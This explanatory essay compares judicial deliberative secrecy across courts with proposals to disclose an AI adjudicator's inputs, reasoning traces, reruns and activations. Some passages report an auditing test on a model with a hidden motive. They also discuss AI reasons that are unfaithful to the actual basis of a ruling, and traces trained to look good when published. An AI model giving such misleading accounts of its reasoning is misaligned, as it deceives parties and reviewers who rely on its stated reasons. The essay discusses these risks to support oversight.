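# Secret Judicial Deliberation and the Disclosure of an AI Adjudicator's Internal Process

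## What courts publish and what an AI adjudicator could disclose

Judicial deliberation is the discussion through which judges who have heard a case together decide it. Most courts that sit in panels publish their ruling and the reasons for it, but keep confidential what the judges said and wrote to each other beforehand, along with any provisional votes. This practice is called deliberative secrecy. The judges write the published reasons knowing that the parties and the public will read them.

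An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a dispute itself rather than helping a human judge decide it. Its operator could store every instruction it received, every word it generated while reaching a ruling and every number it computed. The operator could then give these records to anyone who wants to check the ruling, such as an appeal court, an auditor, one of the parties or a member of the public. The records might expose errors that published reasons hide, but they might also be too long to use, and the prospect of disclosure might change how the system decides.

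### From hearing to published reasons

At the US Supreme Court, lawyers file written briefs and then argue in open court, normally for half an hour a side. Within days the nine Justices meet in conference. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, a guide from the office that administers the federal courts, only the Justices may be in the room. The Chief Justice speaks first, the others follow in order of seniority, without interruption, and they then vote in the same order. The most junior Justice also answers the door and takes in any reference material the others send for, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*.

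The conference votes are provisional. If the Chief Justice voted with the majority, he or she picks one of its members to write the opinion of the Court; otherwise the longest-serving Justice in the majority chooses. The author circulates a draft and the others answer by memo. According to EBSCO's *Writing of Supreme Court opinions*, a colleague can join the draft, ask for substantive changes, refuse to join, or wait to see what else people write, and the author may go through several versions. Occasionally, enough Justices change their votes after reading the drafts that a dissent becomes the majority opinion. The Supreme Court Historical Society quotes Justice Harry Blackmun, who spoke of Justices stating an initial belief "only to be proved wrong by the honing effect of conference".

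An outsider can attend the argument and read the briefs and final opinions, including dissents. The court publishes the final vote with its decision but keeps the conference discussion, the first round of votes, the drafts and the memos private.

The Court of Justice of the European Union holds public hearings but keeps its judges' disagreements secret. Before the hearing, one judge, the Judge-Rapporteur, prepares a preliminary report on the case, which the Court does not release. In some cases an Advocate General, who advises the Court but takes no part in its deliberation, reads out a proposed solution in open court after the hearing. The Judge-Rapporteur then drafts a judgment, and the judges discuss it alone, without assistants or interpreters and traditionally in French. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice*, they settle on a single text, by majority if necessary. They issue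 no dissents and never disclose the vote, so readers cannot tell whether any judge disagreed, whereas a US Supreme Court judgment can show how many Justices disagreed and why. Public access to the written arguments is also limited. In a direct action, according to the Court's *Following a case*, the public sees the registry's summary of the applicant's claims. When a national court has referred a question, the Court publishes the observations it received once the case is over, unless their author objects.

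Hornkohl, Abubaker and colleagues (2022), in *Judicial Deliberation*, compared the highest civil and constitutional courts of various countries, along with international courts, and found that secrecy was the main feature their deliberations shared. They warn against looking only at the meeting of judges, because preparatory drafts and people other than judges can also shape the decision. A chapter on the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, *The Anatomy of the Deliberation Process at International Criminal Tribunals* (2021), treats the judges' discussions and votes as confidential but the steps they followed as open to description. The operator of an AI adjudicator could likewise explain how the system works in general while withholding what happened in any particular case.

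### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

An AI adjudicator built today would most likely be a large language model, a neural network that continues text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Another set of numbers, the weights, determines how the network turns one layer's activations into the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from case to case.

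A reasoning model generates working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it generates an answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning what fails. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that a trace is ordinary text that the model writes to a scratchpad, with markers around it so that other software can route it away from the user.

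The trace can affect the answer because the model generates each new token from the text so far. But the trace does not contain the whole computation, because the model computes activations to produce each token, and much of the information in them never appears in the text.

### The layers of a full record

The full record of a case is everything the AI adjudicator received and computed in deciding it. It has five layers, and a person can do quite different things with each.

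| Layer | What it holds | Can a person read it? | Nearest equivalent in a human court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The justification issued with the ruling | Yes | The judgment |
| Inputs, instructions and settings | The governing text, the parties' filings, the operator's instructions, the model version and its settings | Yes, with some technical help | The case file |
| Reasoning trace | The text generated before the answer | Yes, if the developer releases it | The judges' notes and conference discussion |
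| Discarded drafts and repeated runs | Versions the system did not issue, and other attempts at the same case | Yes | Circulated drafts and provisional votes |
| Activations and weights | The numbers computed for each token, and the numbers that training fixed | Not directly | None |

The second layer is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another guide for developers, describes an "effort" setting that changes how much reasoning a model does before it answers, so two operators could give the same model the same case and get different amounts of reasoning. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article on using AI to interpret contracts, argues that a human judge who runs a contract through a model in chambers has in substance commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. It proposes that the judge either tell the parties beforehand which model, version,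 prompt and settings the court intends to use, or send the task to a neutral expert.

Reasoning traces are readable in principle, but the large commercial developers mostly do not release them. OpenAI offers customers an optional summary and withholds the raw text, which can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Anthropic also returns at most a summary, written by a different model, and has no setting that returns the original. Its newer models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The customer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to pass back in later turns of the conversation. A court that rented such a model would therefore hold a trace of its own case that it could not read.

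A small experiment on human rights cases shows how little of a model's reasoning can be available to disclose. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess them and predict the ruling. The model spent more tokens on hidden reasoning than on its visible assessment. The summary of that reasoning came back empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. The researchers did not try to grade the hidden part, which they liken to a court's undisclosed deliberations. To keep a full record that anyone could open, an AI adjudicator's operator would need a model with downloadable weights or a special agreement with the developer.

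A released trace may still be hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores traces on length, repetition and how often the model reverses course. It adds a more practical test of whether a weaker model can successfully continue a partial trace.

Discarded drafts are plain text and need little explanation. Repeated runs have no real counterpart in a human court, since judges cannot forget a case and decide it afresh, as an AI adjudicator can. If ninety-eight of a hundred runs end the same way, the ruling is at least stable, but if they split sixty to forty, the parties may reasonably want to know, even when the published reasons sound certain.

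A person who opened a file of activations would see only numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in May 2026, describes a method for translating them into English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to minimize the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 1 would mean perfect recovery, and 0 would be no better than guessing the mean. Their translators scored 0.6 to 0.8.

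The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model wrote next. Claude was completing a couplet about somebody who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In a separate test on a model whose makers had given it a hidden motive, automated auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions and in under 3% without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

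Those results are good evidence that the translations carry real information, but they do not make any single sentence trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that referred to things absent from the text the model was reading, and they advise looking for recurring themes. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also include more unsupported detail, though a different training signal curbed this increase. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the test itself, because successful rebuilding shows that a description contains enough to pick out the activation but not that the description is true of it. A shelf mark similarly leads a librarian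 to the right book without describing its contents. The translator also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

A reviewer might want to check whether a ruling agrees with the text the adjudicator must apply (fidelity). The reviewer might also want to check whether the stated reasoning matches the process that actually produced the ruling (faithfulness).

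Suppose a small republic has a constitution that nobody may amend and an AI adjudicator that must apply it. Article 12 protects "the correspondence of every person", and a definitions clause defines correspondence as any communication that one person addresses to one or more particular persons. Long afterwards, people begin sending "glances", brief images that appear in the recipient's glasses for a few seconds and leave no copy. The police intercept a glance from a woman to her brother, and she brings a case. Article 12 covers the glance because she addressed it to one particular person, which is all the definition requires.

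Real courts face this kind of question with less help from the text. In 2023 Italy's constitutional court announced in *E-MAIL E WHATSAPP SONO CORRISPONDENZA* that prosecutors in Florence had needed the Senate's permission to acquire a senator's e-mails and WhatsApp messages from other people's devices. According to the English version of Canestrini Lex's *Electronic messages are protected correspondence*, the court took "correspondence" to include any communication of thought between two or more specific people, other than face-to-face conversation. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the word covers e-mails, telexes and pager messages but not broadcasts on a public wavelength, according to the guide *Right to Respect for Private and Family Life, Home and Correspondence*. One of the cases that Raina and colleagues used began with a Turkish judge who ruled that internet printouts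 in a letter to a prisoner were neither "books" nor "correspondence", because their origin was unknown and outsiders could have tampered with them. When a text doesn't define its key word, reviewers may disagree about fidelity itself. The invented constitution includes a definition so that there is a right answer to check against.

Suppose the AI adjudicator rules for the woman and cites the definition. The ruling has fidelity and the published reasons are sound. But when an auditor runs the case again with the two sides' filings in the opposite order, the police win, and the reasons are just as fluent. The order of the filings decided the case, but the published reasons did not mention it. The woman was lucky to get what the constitution promised her, and the next person to bring such a case may not get it.

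In a second version, the AI adjudicator rules for the police. It explains that correspondence must leave something the recipient can keep, and that a glance leaves nothing. When the auditor swaps the filings, the ruling stays the same. When the auditor changes the facts so that glances do leave a copy, the woman wins. The explanation is honest because it gives the reason that decided the case, but it misreads the text, since the definition contains no such requirement. Anyone with the constitution and the published reasons can see the mistake without a trace or activations.

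Human judges are open to the same two checks. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which judges decided a mock appeal and explained their decisions in a paragraph. Three reversed the conviction although their reasoning pointed towards upholding it. Readers can detect that kind of mismatch from the written reasons, but they can't tell when the reasons fit the ruling and something else produced it. The foreword *Understanding Constitutional Reasoning* distinguishes what moves a judge from what the judge says, and notes that investigating motives can mean examining beliefs, desires, and the exchanges among judges who deliberate together. Deliberative secrecy makes most of that evidence unavailable.

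An AI adjudicator's full record could supply it, so the first question is whether more disclosure improves review. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that logs of an AI's decision process would let opposing parties and appeal courts look for errors much as they examine a human judge's reasoning. The comparison understates the change, because an appeal court ordinarily examines the published reasons. Those were enough to catch the error about lasting copies, but catching the error about the order of filings took repeated runs, and a trace may not have revealed it either. The deeper layers matter most when the governing text is unclear, because a reviewer who cannot check the ruling against the text has to rely more on the stated reasons being the real ones.

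The second question is whether disclosure changes what is under review. People who know that others are watching may prepare better and work harder (the discipline effect), but they may also avoid dissent, doubt and changes of mind (the conformity effect). A Justice who expected newspapers to report the conference might not risk voicing a first thought that colleagues could prove wrong. Something similar could happen with an AI adjudicator, even if it doesn't feel watched. Developers who know that every trace will become public have a reason to train it to write traces that look good. A reviewer could then learn less from a published trace than from one the developers never expected anyone to see.

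## Why courts keep their deliberations secret

Some countries establish deliberative secrecy by statute, and others through court decisions. The rules differ on how long the secrecy lasts and who may break it. Judges and scholars also defend secrecy for different reasons, some of which support hiding the discussion and others only the votes.

### The legal rules

Article 35 of the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union provides that the Court's deliberations "shall be and shall remain secret", and it sets no time limit. Each judge swears in open court to keep them secret. Azizi (2011), in *Unveiling the EU Courts' Internal Decision-Making Process*, points out that the Advocates General swear the same oath, although they never attend the deliberations. Article 36 requires the Court to state reasons for its judgments and to name the judges who took part. EU citizens have a general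 right to see the institutions' documents, but according to the Court's *Transparency Policy*, that right does not extend to judicial work.

German law puts the duty of secrecy on the individual judge. Section 43 of the German Judiciary Act, in the English version from the Federal Ministry of Justice, requires judges to keep the course of the deliberations and the voting secret, even after they leave service. Section 45 extends the duty to lay judges.

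French judges and prosecutors promise in their oath of office to respect the secrecy of deliberations. The CSM (2025), the national council for the judiciary, quotes the oath at the start of its ethics charter. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2015-506 QPC du 4 décembre 2015* (2015), the practice began in the Middle Ages. Before then, judges gave their opinions in public and might have to defend a ruling in armed combat against the party who appealed. A revolutionary law of 1791 made judges give their opinions aloud in court again, but the constitution of 1795 restored secrecy.

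That commentary accompanies a ruling by France's constitutional court about a search of the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases. Investigating magistrates had seized a report and a draft judgment written by one of its judges, and a man under investigation for influence peddling challenged the seizure. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2015-506 QPC du 4 décembre 2015* (2015), the constitutional court reasoned that the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 guarantees judicial independence and that the secrecy of deliberations follows from independence, which gives secrecy constitutional rank. Parliament may still let investigators seize deliberative papers, but it must set conditions that keep the intrusion proportionate. The rules on police searches contained no such conditions, so the court struck them down.

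In the United States, the protection comes mainly from case law. The best-known case, *Morgan v. United States* (1941), concerned the Secretary of Agriculture, who had fixed the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. A trial court let the agents' lawyers question him under oath about how much of the record he had read and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that nobody may examine a judge in that way and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. He treated the rule for judges as settled, citing a 1904 case. In 2012, the highest court of Massachusetts spelled out the rule after a judicial conduct commission investigating a judge for bias demanded his notes. The court recognised an absolute privilege for a judge's thinking about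 a case and for confidential exchanges with colleagues and staff while deciding it. Investigators may still ask about other matters, such as improper contact with one of the parties.

The Supreme Court of Canada faced a harder request in *MacKeigan v. Hickman* (1989). Donald Marshall Jr. had spent eleven years in prison for a murder he did not commit. The appeal judges who acquitted him also partly blamed him for what had happened, and one of them had been the province's attorney general when Marshall was prosecuted. A public inquiry wanted to ask the judges about both matters, but the Supreme Court held that the inquiry could not compel them to answer.

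Three years later, in *Tremblay v. Quebec*, the same court gave administrative tribunals weaker protection. Two members of a social affairs tribunal had prepared a decision in favour of a welfare claimant. The tribunal's president disagreed, the members discussed the case at a general meeting, and one of the two then changed sides. That produced a tie, which the president broke against the claimant. The Supreme Court allowed testimony about this procedure and held that a tribunal cannot rely on secrecy when there are good grounds to suspect unfairness. Without the testimony, the claimant could not have known that the member changed sides after the president intervened.

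### Secrecy of discussion and secrecy of votes

A court can keep its discussion private and still publish its votes, and courts combine the two in different ways.

| Court | Discussion | Votes | Dissenting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Secret | Secret | None |
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court | Secret | The court may publish the count | Published |
| US Supreme Court | Secret | First votes secret, final votes public | Published |
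| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, when it debates a case orally | Public | Public | None in the written judgment |

The Swiss practice of deliberating in public is the clearest departure from the usual rule of secrecy. Miller and Sastri (1973) described it in *Secrecy and the Supreme Court* while arguing for more openness at the US Supreme Court. One judge circulates a report proposing an outcome, and any colleague who disagrees tells the presiding judge in advance. On the day of decision, the judges meet in a courtroom in front of journalists, lawyers and members of the public. The reporting judge reads the report, the opposing judge answers, the others join in, and they vote by show of hands. The written judgment does not record the dissenting votes, so people who attend learn more about the decision than people who read only the judgment.

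Under the present federal statute, the Swiss judges debate in public only if they disagree or one of them asks for it. They settle most cases by circulating a draft. Article 54 of the *Swiss Civil Procedure Code of 19 December 2008* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2008) lets each canton decide whether its civil courts deliberate in public. Mexico's Supreme Court also conferred in public when Miller and Sastri wrote, and Brazil's now does so on live television.

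Miller and Sastri concluded from these courts that judges do not need secrecy to reach decisions. In the same journal issue, the political scientist J. Woodford Howard replied in *Comment on Secrecy and the Supreme Court* (1973) that the comparison proves less than it seems to. Few of the courts that deliberate openly have had the US Supreme Court's power over national policy, and Howard mentions rumours, without giving a source, that Swiss judges met privately before big cases. Even on Miller and Sastri's account, the judges exchange views on the report before the public session, so the audience sees only part of the deliberation. The Swiss example shows that a court can decide cases in front of an audience, but not whether its judges speak as freely there as they would in private.

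### Candour and changes of mind

Frankfurter believed that the Supreme Court could not work under the kind of publicity that Congress and the President face. According to the argument from candour, judges decide better when they tell each other what they think, including ideas they are unsure of, and they will hold some of this back if outsiders can listen, so deliberations should be secret. A closely related argument is that judges who deliberate in public will tend to keep their first opinions even when a colleague has a better one, because abandoning a public position makes a judge look weak or inconsistent.

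Miller and Sastri answer that Supreme Court Justices have their jobs for life and so can speak frankly in open court. They argue that the public has a right to know what Justices think about important public questions, even when the Justices would rather not say it. They add that Justices do change their minds in public. In 1942 Justices Black, Douglas and Murphy announced in a published opinion that they had been wrong in 1940 to let schools force children to salute the flag.

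Howard had read the conference notes of Justices Murphy and Burton while working on a biography of Murphy. Justice Black switched sides after the private discussion had begun in *Martin v. Struthers*, about a ban on door-to-door leafleting, and in *Colegrove v. Green*, about unequal electoral districts, changing the result both times. Justice Douglas did the same in *Terminiello v. Chicago*, a free speech case. These examples fit the argument better than the flag salute does, because each justice switched within a single case, while colleagues were still trying to persuade each other. They do not show that Black would have kept his original position if reporters had been present. Showing that would require comparing similar judges deciding similar cases in private and in public, and Howard concedes that nobody had such a comparison.

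His other point about candour does not depend on judges being timid. Judges test a proposed rule by applying it to imaginary cases. When the Court considered in 1947 whether a state could pay for children's bus rides to religious schools, Justice Rutledge proposed forbidding state aid to any private school, although no such general ban was before the Court. If judges tested rules like that in public, lawyers and officials might treat the remarks as a forecast of the next ruling. A court that is supposed to decide one dispute at a time would then in effect be announcing policy on many. Miller and Sastri do not reply to this point directly, although Swiss judges presumably face the same difficulty.

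### Compromise and the single voice

Several judges usually have to sign one text. They agree on it by trading changes in wording and dropping points that a colleague will not accept, and each concession is harder to make in front of people who would see it as a defeat. One argument for secrecy is therefore that a court that needs joint opinions needs somewhere private to negotiate them. Another is that judges should settle their differences in private and publish one answer, because lower courts and officials must know what to do, and people who dislike a ruling will resist it more if they can see that the judges were divided.

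Howard's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. According to Chief Justice Earl Warren, the Justices discussed the case week after week without voting, so that nobody would become attached to a side. They eventually ruled unanimously. Howard thinks an early vote would have gone six to three, which would have been a weak basis for ordering such a large social change. This is probably the best example in favor of secrecy, though an unusual one. Miller and Sastri observe that by 1973 the Court rarely decided a case unanimously, so Americans were already living with a court that disagreed in public.

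The practice of issuing a single opinion for the court was controversial from the start. The first Supreme Court Justices followed English practice, and each delivered his own opinion. Chief Justice John Marshall, who took office in 1801, had them confer in private and usually announced the result himself, although one historian dates the change to before his time. Thomas Jefferson complained that nobody could tell how many Justices agreed, which ones or why. He wrote that the practice was "smothering evidence", which made it impossible to impeach a Justice for a bad decision. Miller and Sastri infer that Marshall wanted this protection, since Congress had recently put one of his colleagues on trial. The inference is plausible, but Jefferson was Marshall's political enemy, and the episode also shows why judges might have needed protection.

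The critics have a stronger point about compromise. The more a court relies on private bargaining, the less readers can learn from its published reasons about how it decided. Miller and Sastri borrow a description of Supreme Court opinions as "desperately negotiated documents". If five judges agree on a paragraph because it is vague enough for each of them, it may not give any judge's actual reason for the ruling.

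Europeans have argued over much the same question in deciding whether to allow dissenting opinions. Azizi, a judge at the EU's General Court for sixteen years, thinks a visible split makes a judgment look optional. When Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against crucifixes in classrooms in 1995, the popular press attacked the decision as one that only five of the eight judges supported. He also predicts more litigation, because a party that lost by one vote will be tempted to appeal, and others in the same position may bring new cases, hoping the minority view wins next time.

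Supporters of dissents reply that courts that allow them have kept their authority. Miller and Sastri cite the Dutch jurist J. H. W. Verzijl, who found that published disagreement had not weakened the International Court of Justice, even though that court depends on states choosing to obey it. Dissents can also improve the majority's opinion before the court publishes it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 2010 that Justice Scalia's draft dissent had improved her opinion in the case that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women. Azizi himself grants that argument with opposing views refines the law. His prediction about litigation also assumes that it is good for people to think the law more settled than it is. But a litigant who knows that a rule survived by one vote can better judge the chances of changing it.

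In *Van Gend & Loos* (1963), the EU Court's predecessor held that individuals could rely on European treaty law directly in national courts. According to *For History's Sake* (Reestman and Claes, 2014), later historical research found that the judges had split four to three. Governments and national courts saw only a single judgment, and the ruling became a foundation of EU law. The appearance of agreement may well have helped the ruling gain acceptance, but it also kept Europeans from knowing how contested the decision had been.

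A court can publish dissents and still keep its discussions secret. The Unified Patent Court hears patent cases for a group of EU states. The secrecy rule in its statute, as reproduced in the EPO's *Chapter IV*, matches the EU Court's word for word. The contents list in IPPT's *UPC Statute* includes a provision on dissenting opinions two articles later.

### Independence from pressure

Azizi's case for secrecy depends on how EU judges get and keep their posts. They serve six-year terms, which their home governments can propose to renew. A judge who wants another term, or who will need another job afterwards, has a reason to please the people who can provide it. If those people cannot find out how the judge voted, they cannot reward or punish the vote. Azizi adds that even the appearance of such pressure matters, because European human rights law requires courts to be independent and to look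 it.

This argument is convincing for the EU Court, but, as Azizi accepts, it works only while judges' terms remain short and renewable. Governments could give judges much of the same protection by appointing them to a single long term. Azizi also worries about the influence of later employers, and suggests choosing judges who are close to retirement.

Miller and Sastri think secrecy can make improper influence harder to detect. In Marshall's day, people suspected that he was dictating other Justices' decisions, even in cases from which he had withdrawn. In the twentieth century, they suspected law clerks of improper influence. William Rehnquist, a former clerk who later became Chief Justice, wrote in 1957 that clerks could influence which cases the Court agreed to hear, and that their unconscious bias leaned left. Open deliberation would have let the public check such suspicions.

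Howard doubts that life tenure is enough to protect judges. Federal trial judges in the American South had it, and some of them still gave in to local hostility over school desegregation and voting rights. But trial judges usually sit alone, so everyone knows how they decided, and no rule about deliberations could have protected them. The example supports hiding votes, but it gives much less support to secret deliberations at the US Supreme Court, where an angry public or politician can see every Justice's final vote.

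Judges can also put pressure on each other. In East German criminal courts, lay judges voted before professional ones and younger judges before older ones, with the presiding judge last. *Strafprozessrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StPO 1968* (1968), a commentary on the code of criminal procedure, explains that this order was meant to keep less senior judges from simply following the others. At the US Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice votes first, secrecy shields junior Justices from outside pressure, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether they defer to their seniors.

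### Finality

The losing side in any case has a motive to attack the way the judges decided it. If it could call the judges as witnesses, every important judgment could lead to a second trial about the first, and the loser of that trial would have the same motive. Disputes have to end, so the law sends the losing side to an appeal court, which reviews the judgment and the evidence but not the judges' thoughts. The same concern helps explain why the rule in *Morgan* covers officials who decide cases as well as judges.

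The argument is strongest against questioning judges, since it would take up their time and they might misremember or defend themselves. It is weaker against handing over existing documents, and weaker still when there is specific evidence that something went wrong. *Tremblay* and the French ruling both allow exceptions without requiring judges to explain every decision. The inquiry in *MacKeigan* wanted to find out how the justice system had failed an innocent man, not to reopen the acquittal, so finality offers little reason to refuse it.

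### Published reasons as a substitute

Most defenders of secrecy accept that it reduces accountability, and they expect the published reasons to compensate. Azizi calls a full and clear statement of reasons the necessary counterweight to secret deliberation. In his view, the public can hold a court to account if people can check whether the ruling follows from the law, and a well-reasoned judgment contains everything they need to do so. He argues that knowing which judge said what adds nothing legally relevant, and that a competent legal scholar can work out the alternative arguments without reading a dissent. Because governments appoint EU judges to be independent, he does not think the judges owe voters an explanation of their individual views.

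When deliberations are secret, the quality of a court's reasons matters a great deal, and Azizi acknowledges complaints that some Court of Justice judgments are too brief. The Advocate General's published opinion partly makes up for this in important cases.

Miller and Sastri think even long opinions leave out the decisive step. In a hard case, a judge can usually start from at least two respectable legal principles that lead to opposite results. The judge's choice between them settles the case, but the opinion seldom explains that choice. They also take seriously the view of Jerome Frank, an American judge and legal theorist, that judges often reach a result by intuition and look for supporting principles afterwards.

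Azizi is mostly concerned with fidelity, while Miller and Sastri want faithfulness. But the point they take from Frank counts against their own proposal. If judges reach results by intuition, they may not know their own reasons, and a transcript of the conference would mostly contain more justifications. Miller and Sastri themselves remark that judges fail to explain the process coherently to one another. Disclosing the conference would reveal bargains and changes of mind, but not necessarily why a judge found one side convincing.

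The case against secrecy is stronger for the information that judges use. Justices and their clerks do their own research, and the parties may never learn of it. The government once arranged for a leading legal historian to spend a year writing a history of treason for the Court. A party who does not know about such material cannot correct mistakes in it. The Court could fix this by disclosing the material and letting both sides respond, while still keeping its discussions secret.

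### Good decisions or judges' reputations

If secrecy exists to protect decisions, the need for it should fade once a decision is out. Leaks are a worry only until the day of the ruling, though they can be serious before then. A leaked vote in a large merger case could make somebody rich, and in 1857 Justice Catron told President Buchanan in advance how the Court would rule in *Dred Scott*, the case that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Protecting candour justifies secrecy for longer, because a judge who expects to read the conference notes in next year's newspapers will speak carefully today. But probably few judges would hold back because of what historians might read in sixty years.

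Germany's Constitutional Court keeps its drafts and voting papers closed for sixty years, according to Reestman and Claes. France's constitutional court opens its minutes after twenty-five years. The EU Court has set no date for disclosure, and Reestman and Claes say they cannot believe anyone would defend keeping its deliberations secret forever.

Howard defends secret conferences but finds secrecy after the ruling harder to justify. He thinks deceased Justices' papers should go to public archives, after a delay long enough to keep them from disturbing current cases. A Justice's old notes could mislead people about a question that is still open, because the Justice may have since changed position. Howard held back some of what he found in Murphy's papers for this reason. Justice Black, by contrast, ordered his conference notes destroyed, which filled more than six hundred binders. Burning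 them could not improve any decision already made, but knowing that he could burn them may have made Black franker while he was on the Court.

Karl Llewellyn, a legal theorist quoted by Miller and Sastri, suspected that courts first adopted secrecy for practical reasons, when they began to postpone their decisions instead of ruling at the end of argument. He thought they later kept it partly to protect themselves from criticism. Miller and Sastri add that the Justices fear losing their image as infallible finders of the law. Like Miller and Sastri, Howard firmly rejects secrecy as a way of preserving the Court's mystique. On this evidence, the case for privacy while judges are deciding is fairly good, though largely untested, but the case for permanent secrecy is poor.

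A court can hide its disagreements from the public but show them to those who review its rulings, even while a case is still open to appeal. Under the East German code, a judge who was outvoted could write a dissenting opinion, which went into the case file in a sealed envelope. Judges who later reviewed the ruling could open it, and *Strafprozessrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StPO 1968* explains that the outvoted judge's view was important for their review. The same commentary defends secrecy towards everyone else as a guarantee of judicial independence and of the authority of rulings. East Germany was a dictatorship whose courts answered to the ruling party, so its claims about independence deserve little weight, but an independent court could also keep sealed dissents for reviewing judges.

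## Arguments and proposals about disclosing an AI adjudicator's process

Most of the reasons for keeping judges' deliberations secret concern how people behave when others are watching. An AI adjudicator has no career to protect, so some lawyers and computer scientists think its operator should disclose far more than a court does. The companies that build reasoning models have mostly argued against such disclosure, and one of their arguments closely resembles the judges' argument from candour.

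### The case for disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that the record already exists, because an AI adjudicator's software can save its inputs and working text automatically. In a human court, much of what shapes a ruling is never recorded. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, describes this from experience as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. Before ruling, a judge makes dozens of small choices, such as which filing to read first and which facts deserve most attention. A law clerk's first thoughts are absorbed into a memo, and the judge's reactions to the memo lead to more research. Dominguez Braswell could not list all the choices that shaped one of her own rulings. To disclose a human deliberation in full, somebody would have to create a new record.

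An AI adjudicator also doesn't risk losing standing with colleagues, as a judge may by trying out a bad idea in conference. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* contrasts the opacity that people readily accept in human decisions with AI tools that "invite scrutiny". The association has an interest in this comparison because it offers an AI arbitrator. Outsiders can scrutinise such a tool only as far as its operator allows.

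The strongest argument is that an AI's published reasons may not be faithful to how it reached its decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, considers what courts should demand of US government agencies that use AI to decide claims. He writes that the reasons for a frontier model's decision exist, if anywhere, in activation patterns that people cannot yet interpret. If a court asked for an explanation, the agency could supply a plausible one that had nothing to do with the decision. Caputo accepts that human officials do this too. His argument is a good reason not to rely on published reasons alone, but it does not by itself justify publishing reasoning traces, because a trace is also text and might also have nothing to do with the decision.

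### What the proposals would disclose

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* comes closest to proposing disclosure of everything a person could read. It proposes a "discoverable record" containing the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, its intermediate reasoning steps and the results of any checks it ran on its own work. It also sketches a system for small consumer claims, such as those under €10,000, in which a language model only extracts the facts and conventional software applies written rules to them. The software lists the rules it applied, in order, and the facts it applied each one to. This list is faithful because it records the steps that produced the result, but it cannot explain why the language model extracted those facts and missed others.

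*Thumb on the scale* (2026) is about AI models that grade or judge other work, and it borrows ideas from the umpires of war games. It recommends that anyone who publishes AI-judged results disclose the judge's settings: the model's exact version, the company serving it, the temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), the token limit and the thinking setting. They should also describe the harness, the software around the model, including what it does when the model refuses to answer. If a single model did the judging, they should report how many rulings change when another developer's model judges the same items.

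The same work recommends using ordinary software for whatever can be checked mechanically, and then stating how much of the result depends on the model. If the model controls 15% of a score, replacing it can move the score by at most 15%. A court could use such software to check filing deadlines and claim limits. But unlike a score, a ruling is usually for one side or the other, so the part left to the model may decide it entirely.

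Caputo proposes that agencies compile a "Model and System Dossier", which would describe the system more than the individual case. It would cover what the system does, whether a person reviews its outputs, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups and how it responds to attempts to break it. It would also log every change to the system, name the officials responsible, and list which explanations of individual decisions are available, with their known weaknesses. The dossier would be part of the official record of the agency's action, so a claimant could challenge a gap in it in court.

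The operator's instructions are easy to hide and can strongly affect a decision. A column in Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, points out that AI research tools for lawyers probably run on many hidden instructions about how to reach an answer. In the invented case about the intercepted glance, a one-line instruction to resolve doubts in favour of the police could decide the outcome without appearing in the published reasons.

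In January 2026, a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm, published a proposal for prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody has to decide what happened. The market would choose an AI judge and fix its weights in advance, so that people could examine the whole arrangement before betting. ForkLog's *Expert* attributes the idea to Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and reports his example of Venezuela's presidential election. People had bet more than $6 million on the result, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud.

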